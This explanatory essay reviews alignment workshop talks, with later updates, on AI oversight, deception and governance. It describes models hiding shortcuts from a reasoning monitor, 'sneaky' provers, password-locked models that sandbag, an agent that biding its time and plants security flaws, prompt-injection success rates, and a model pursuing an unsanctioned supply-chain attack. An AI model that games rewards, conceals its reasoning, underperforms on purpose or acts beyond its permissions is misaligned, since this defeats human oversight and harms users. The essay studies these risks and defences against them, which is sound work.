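The critic was meant to help people judge better, but these results do not show that it does. To test that, the team gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that worked and one that did not. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working one and could not run the code. Those with critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'", whereas McAleese and colleagues wrote of "broadly negative results". They suspected that the test had put the critic at a disadvantage. They had sampled the solving model many times to find solutions with errors that people would struggle to see, while the critic had only one attempt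 at each solution. Leike hoped that a stronger critic would show a clearer effect.

How much a critic helps also depends on how much people trust it. Raters who accept everything it reports will accept the bugs it invents, but it can't help raters who reject everything. In a lightning talk on fact-checking with AI assistance, Sophie Bridgers argued for a balanced approach to trust, according to Tan.

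### Solutions that people can check

Another way to help the judge is to make the work easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People took longer to check them and made more mistakes.

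The researchers then set up a game between a small model, the verifier, and a much larger one, the prover. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier. When its instructions were to be helpful, it earned rewards for convincing solutions that were correct. When they were to be sneaky, it earned them for convincing solutions that were wrong.

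The new solutions, good and bad, went into the verifier's training data for the next round. Unlike debaters, the helpful and sneaky provers never reply to each other.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People who had 45 seconds to check each of the helpful prover's solutions also became faster and more accurate, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. This surprised Leike and made him more willing to run oversight experiments with small models in place of people, which is much quicker.

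However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller, though different settings might have fixed that. The experiment used only one set of easy problems with known answers, so it did not test the method where true labels are unavailable.

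Leike thought the obvious mistake had been to make the model think in the same text that the verifier had to read. The model could instead think freely and then write up a clear solution, but the team had not tried this. Kirchner and colleagues also preferred this approach for safety reasons, warning that training pressure on a model's reasoning might encourage the model to hide its intentions.

Google has since published evidence of something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. Over the run, the reasoning used 61% fewer terms associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts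 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but it shows that a system's reasoning can start to look better while its behaviour gets worse.

### An automated alignment researcher

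Leike wanted to use these methods to build an AI system that does alignment research. He argued that people would need a system only slightly better than they are at the research, and aligned well enough that they could trust its work. That system could then help align its successors, so people would not have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves.

Alignment research is itself one of the tasks without true labels to show whether a piece of work is good. Leike proposed starting with examples of human research, then having people judge the system's own research. He would then give the judges AI assistance, add whatever generalization could contribute, and measure the results using planted flaws.

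The plan depends on his claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. There is some reason to doubt this, since Marks and Nanda disagreed in 2025 about what the same test of sparse autoencoders showed. A flawed experiment may also be much harder to spot than a bug, because no one can run a conclusion like code to see whether it fails.

AI systems have become much more capable since 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it could also work on alignment. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026)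 estimated that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures cover AI research in general and measure how often agents finish a task. Leike's plan also needs people to be able to trust results they cannot easily check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried about the pace and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

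### Elicitation and deception

All three experiments were about elicitation. Leike raised the objection that a model that leaves some of its ability unused may only be lazy, and not very dangerous. A more serious worry is a model that deceives people, for instance by slipping small security flaws into the code it writes and exploiting them later. He answered that solving elicitation would also solve a large part of deception, though he called this a bold claim and invited the audience to disagree.

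One of his arguments was that developers use models to score other models in training and to watch them after release, and that a monitor using its full ability will miss less. If tricks are easier to detect than to devise, a monitor should be able to catch any trick from an agent of similar size. But the experiment with pairs of programs did not show that critics make hard flaws easy to spot. A monitor built from the same model as the agent might also share its aims. And the run at Google suggests that a model under pressure from a monitor can learn to leave out the evidence.

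Leike also argued that a model putting all its ability into its task has none left for plotting. He acknowledged that a model could "bide its time", working honestly on almost every task and turning on people only in very rare cases, but replied that it would still have to use some capacity on every task to decide whether the moment had come. His argument is weakest against such a model, because that decision might take very little capacity, perhaps no more than recognising an unusual situation, and a test of how well the model works would probably not detect the difference.

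Finally, developers could apply elicitation to deception. They could train a model to lie or plant security flaws as well as it can, check whether their defences catch it, and strengthen them if not. This is Leike's most convincing argument because the test can show developers that their defences don't work. As with other planted flaws, the weakness is that a model deliberately trained to deceive may behave differently from one that deceives without such training.

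Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's lightning talk gave some support to the link between elicitation and deception. It covered "password-locked" models, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless a prompt contains a password. These models stand in for a system that underperforms on purpose. Tan reports that further training could bring out the hidden ability. That would help developers learn what a model can do, but not what it will do when it gets the chance.

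### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described himself as one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. In his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told the audience what might happen to their field if it followed the same path as his.

His field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that an image classifier recognised with 88% confidence. After changes that people could hardly see, the classifier was 99% confident that the cat was guacamole. This mistake is harmless, but researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and still could not reliably prevent such errors. In 2020 the best accuracy under attack on a standard set of images was rising steadily and seemed on course for about 90% by 2024, but it then levelled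 off. Carlini also played a recording of himself testing a defence from a leading security conference earlier that year. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to 5% under attack.

Carlini was most concerned that image classifiers are the easy case. The goal is precisely defined, because the altered picture should get the same label as the original. Researchers also have a standard way to search for failures automatically, and Carlini said he could find out in two days whether a defence worked.

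Language models have neither advantage. A developer may want a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 when an answer does this and 0 when it doesn't. Even with such a formula, an automatic search would be hard, because it works best when the score improves gradually and the inputs can change by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words. People therefore have to look for failures by hand, and they don't know what they have missed.

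Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images. Carlini said it might be, but that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded. In one set of tests in 2026, safeguards stopped most attacks but not all. Attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026).

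One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them. The model may still be vulnerable to kinds of attack they did not think of. Stephen Casper's lightning talk covered more general forms of both this training and the testing that goes with it.

Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require them to solve adversarial examples first. Leike's monitors may not meet that condition, because a monitor is a classifier that a deceptive agent is trying to get past. Carlini also reasoned that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, the model will not misbehave by accident either. But a defence that fails against a determined attacker may still catch a model that is not trying to evade it, so weak monitors can be useful.

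The mathematics experiment shows how hard it is to establish more than that. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers in three ways. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but the researchers had no simple way to check whether a verifier would withstand every possible sneaky prover.

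## The case for rules, institutions and measured thresholds

Leike and Carlini dealt with whether a developer can tell that its system is misbehaving. The panellists spent more of their time on why a developer might release a dangerous system anyway and who could stop it.

### What alignment would leave unsolved

David Krueger put the risk that AI leads to human extinction, or something equivalent, at perhaps 70 or 80%. He thought a perfect solution to alignment, which he considered unrealistic, would cut that risk by about half. He offered no calculation for either figure. He attributed the remaining risk to competition, in which companies and countries can each take a risk that is bad for everyone, as they do with greenhouse gas emissions. As he had told the New Orleans workshop, nobody has a proper incentive to pay for safety when everyone shares the benefit. He therefore disliked the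 division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. He thought most of the danger comes from developers who know, or could have guessed, that a system is risky and release it because their business might otherwise fail.

Gillian Hadfield was most concerned about destabilization. Societies depend on people having stable expectations about how others will behave, and developers were preparing to release AI agents in large numbers into markets and politics. She thought the field focused far too much on aligning a single system with someone's preferences. Economists instead assume that people are self-interested and ask which institutions, such as property and contract law, make their dealings turn out well for society.

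Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, supported Hadfield with a standard puzzle, the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents can want almost exactly what humanity wants and still produce a terrible result. Each agent names a whole number from 2 to 100, and society receives the lower one. Both agents value what society receives, but if their numbers differ, the agent with the lower number gains 2 and the other loses 2. If both name 100, either can do better by naming 99, because 99 + 2 = 101. The same reasoning applies at 99 and at each number below it, so both end up naming 2. Conitzer also recommended using social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, to decide whose feedback should train a model.

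Two other lightning talks also widened the subject. Zhang (2024), in *Research Proposal*, divided alignment into three layers: controlling a system in real time, deciding whose goals it should serve within an organization, and regulating its effects on society. Tamkin (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, warned that people could lose track of many fast agents even if each one was harmless. He suggested measuring how far people's skills decay and how easily they can take back control.

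Krueger and Hadfield disagreed about how much to expect from existing institutions. Krueger worried that AI would amplify the world's existing problems, including inequality and the use of money to manipulate people. Hadfield replied that nobody was going to fix politics and economics and then put the result into a model. She said developers should build systems that courts and regulators can correct, and complained that they were not building the "handholds" for this. One of her examples was a way for a model to call a lawyer to ask what is allowed. Krueger's concern applies to these systems too, because they are only as safe as the institutions that govern them. But his own remedy, a broad effort that brings in journalists, officials and civil society, would have to work through many of the same institutions.

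### Red lines and second-best solutions

Robert Trager thought that governments would act if researchers could show them a clear threshold beyond which AI would be disastrous, but he doubted that researchers would find many. He thought it more likely that the features that make a system useful would also make it risky, and that safety research would reduce the risk at a given level of usefulness without eliminating it. Companies might then use the improvement to build more powerful systems at the same risk, in which case technical work alone would not be enough.

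Trager also worried that the field was putting its resources into ideal solutions that may not exist. Impossibility theorems in social choice theory show that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable demand, so a more useful question is which rules work acceptably for the disagreements people are likely to have. For AI, his leading candidate for a more useful question was how to verify agreements. If countries agreed not to race, each would need to know that the others were complying, and he saw little work on how they could find out. He also suggested that companies renting out computing power could act like banks, which refuse payments that raise red flags. Researchers would first have to establish what these companies can learn about their customers' work.

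Victoria Krakovna wanted more concrete threat models, or accounts of how a harm would come about, and more examples of systems misbehaving. Companies need these to decide what they would have to see before they stopped. Developers would use her red lines to recognize when a system was getting too close to danger, whereas Russell's were acts that a system must never commit. Trager agreed that vague warnings would not persuade politicians. But if he was right about the trade-off, a red line would be partly a convention, like a speed limit, so people would have to negotiate it as well as discover it.

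Krueger thought developers should already have stopped at the level of GPT-4, because they could not say with high confidence what their systems would do. Krakovna was somewhat more hopeful because language models were not very agentic for how capable they were, which suggested slower progress and more time to intervene. The research agents that OpenAI described in 2026 weaken that reason for hope.

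When asked what was overrated, Krueger said he would once have named mechanistic interpretability, but had not kept up with it. More broadly, he complained that the field leans heavily towards technical machine learning. Krakovna mentioned that evaluations were popular, but thought more of them would still help, since developers could adopt the best. Hadfield raised a more basic objection to evaluations, that tests of one model cannot show what happens when many interact.

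### Governments in "watch and wait" mode

In *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI*, Toner (2024) reviewed the rules that governments and companies had made since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She found them light and precautionary, and described governments as mostly in "watch and wait" mode.

The European Union and the United States both used the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must notify the EU, assess and manage risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and required developers to notify the government and share test results. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone has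 tested the model, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

China had two sets of regulations, one aimed mainly at deepfakes and the other at chatbots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks, and about a dozen more companies had promised to do the same. Toner said the details were still unsettled in nearly every case.

Some of her explanations were political. Congress was barely functioning, an election was coming, and officials had reasonable fears of harming innovation and competition. Governments also lacked technical staff. The rest she traced to three gaps that researchers could help to fill:

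- **Concepts.** The EU regulated "general-purpose AI with systemic risk" and the United States "dual-use foundation models". China used two terms with nearly the same definition.
- **Evidence.** Rules meant to prevent a harm have to come before it, so lawmakers cannot point to cases. Toner suggested looking for early components of the problem, such as signs of deception.
- **Consensus.** Experienced experts held wildly different views on how fast AI would advance and what to fear from it.

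### What became of the rules

The European rules have gone furthest. The duties on developers of the most advanced models began on 2 August 2025, and according to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on managing the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, obtaining access to models for evaluation and ordering corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

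The Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI have been delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delay does not directly affect the powers over model developers. A bigger doubt is whether the EU's AI Office has enough staff to use those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

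In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. California law now uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶. The state's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but a year later signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers of models above that threshold to publish safety frameworks. China added labelling rules for AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

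The gaps Toner identified have narrowed unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on the main thresholds for hacking ability, but only among the forum's member AI companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), released in July, covers research priorities from evaluations to the risk of losing control of AI, which are easier to agree on than how much risk to accept.

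Some of the missing evidence has come from the British government. Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley's update on its AI Safety Institute highlighted global efforts in AI safety, according to Tan. By May 2024 the institute had begun to publish test results, and it had over 30 technical researchers, according to *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024). Now called the AI Security Institute, it has measured a steep rise in AI models' hacking ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. In October 2026 the institute published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software or suppliers that others rely on. That is closer to the evidence of misalignment Toner wanted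 than anything she could cite in Vienna.

In a lightning talk on the technical work that rules depend on, Ben Bucknall defined technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It can identify where governments need to step in, inform their choice between policies, and supply the tools to enforce them. One open problem is how to check that a developer trained a model on the data it claims to have used. Bucknall stressed that such tools only support political and social solutions. A year later, he and Trager were among the organizers of an ICML workshop on the subject (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*).

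### Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities

Phuong spoke after Toner and, in *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024), presented evaluations as a way for technical researchers to help with policy. Regulators can use a threshold on computing power to decide which models to examine, and evaluations are supposed to show what those models can do.

Phuong began with early signs of danger. In an OpenAI study, experts judged that people with access to a language model had planned a biological attack slightly better than people without it. A group led by Daniel Kang had shown that agents built on language models could hack websites on their own. An audience member asked whether a language model's help with biology was so different from access to a biology professor, which most people would consider a good thing. Phuong replied that wider access to knowledge is usually good, but perhaps not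 when it helps undergraduates build biological weapons. She hoped that evaluations would help people agree on where to draw the line, and did not think the companies alone should draw it.

Google DeepMind had published its first *Frontier Safety Framework* two months earlier. It set out seven threat models, including AI acting autonomously, hacking, helping amateurs or experts create biological threats, and doing the work of machine learning researchers. The framework used the term "critical capability levels" for the points at which a model may pose severe risks. Evaluations were meant to give a warning some time before a model reached one, so that the company could restrict what the model did for users or improve security.

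Phuong described four kinds of test:

- **Cybersecurity.** An agent works on "Capture the Flag" challenges, puzzles with deliberate security flaws that were designed mainly for entertainment and training.
- **Persuasion.** The model talks to volunteers, and the researchers measure how well it builds trust, manipulates, lies, and argues openly for something against the person's interests.
- **Self-proliferation.** These tests cover skills that an AI system would need to support itself without people, such as setting up accounts and raising money. Others test whether it can do machine learning research.
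- **Self-reasoning.** The tests measure whether an agent can work out facts about itself and the restrictions around it.

None of these was yet "at threshold", by which she meant hard and realistic enough that a pass would justify radical action and convince people outside the company. The hacking puzzles were mostly too easy, and the link between the tests and the threat models was "very rough". A model that fails a simple version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one, so easy tests are informative until models pass them, after which they lose most of their value.

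That point was approaching quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, and Phuong reported that it scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. Her team then tried to get the best performance they could from the models, and within a few weeks raised the scores by roughly another 30%. That was a larger gain than the new model had brought, so a low score may only mean that the testers haven't tried hard enough.

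### Measuring how close a model is

Pass-or-fail tests give little warning, because a model can improve a great deal before it passes. Phuong wanted a measure that changed smoothly, so researchers could plot it over time and predict when a model would pass.

One way to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task is to divide the task into stages and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how a team did this for implementing a research paper. They prepared a starting point for each of four stages and ran the agent ten times from each. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed every unguided run. Because an agent has to get through all four stages, the small chances multiply, and the team's upper estimate for completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. However, an agent working alone might reach a stage in a different state from the one the researchers prepared, and Højmark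 and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates of this kind can be too low.

Phuong's other methods measure in bits how much help an agent needs. In one, the agent proposes several options and a person chooses the best. Choosing one of eight options provides at most 3 bits of help, because 8 = 2³. If that isn't enough, a person solves the task and the researchers check how likely the agent was to take each step. A step that the agent gives probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

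Suppose the solution has three steps, to which the agent gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. They cost

1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits.

The chance of the agent taking all three steps unaided is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64, or 2⁻⁶. If its successor takes them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the chance rises to 1/16, or 2⁻⁴. Measured in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance), this is a fall from 6 to 4. Both would fail most attempts, so a test with only a few runs could easily miss a fourfold improvement.

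The weakness is that the person's solution is only one way to do the task. An agent that would solve it differently may give the person's steps very low probabilities, and so seem to need more help than it does. The test would then underestimate the agent's ability, which is the worse kind of error in a safety test.

### The forecast of 2025 or 2027

In late 2023 Google DeepMind asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when frontier models would reach critical capability levels. For some of the levels, they predicted 2025 or 2027.

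The record so far is mixed. By early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse, because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That is weaker than finding that a model has reached the level, but the framework was meant to trigger action in this situation. The earlier date for AI research looks premature. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. The forecasts for 2027 could still come true.

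Changes to the levels also make the forecast hard to score. The framework's first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. By November 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it also covered harmful manipulation and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and included an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of the critical levels to the threats that needed the strictest handling. In April 2026 the company added a separate set of "tracked" levels in some domains.

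There are good reasons to revise a first attempt, and Phuong had asked for clearer thresholds. But the company that revises the thresholds also runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. The European Commission's right to evaluate models is one outside check. Hadfield proposed another in a talk at FAR.AI's March 2026 workshop, listed in Hadfield's *Talks & Lectures* as "AI Regulatory Capacity with Independent Verification Organizations".
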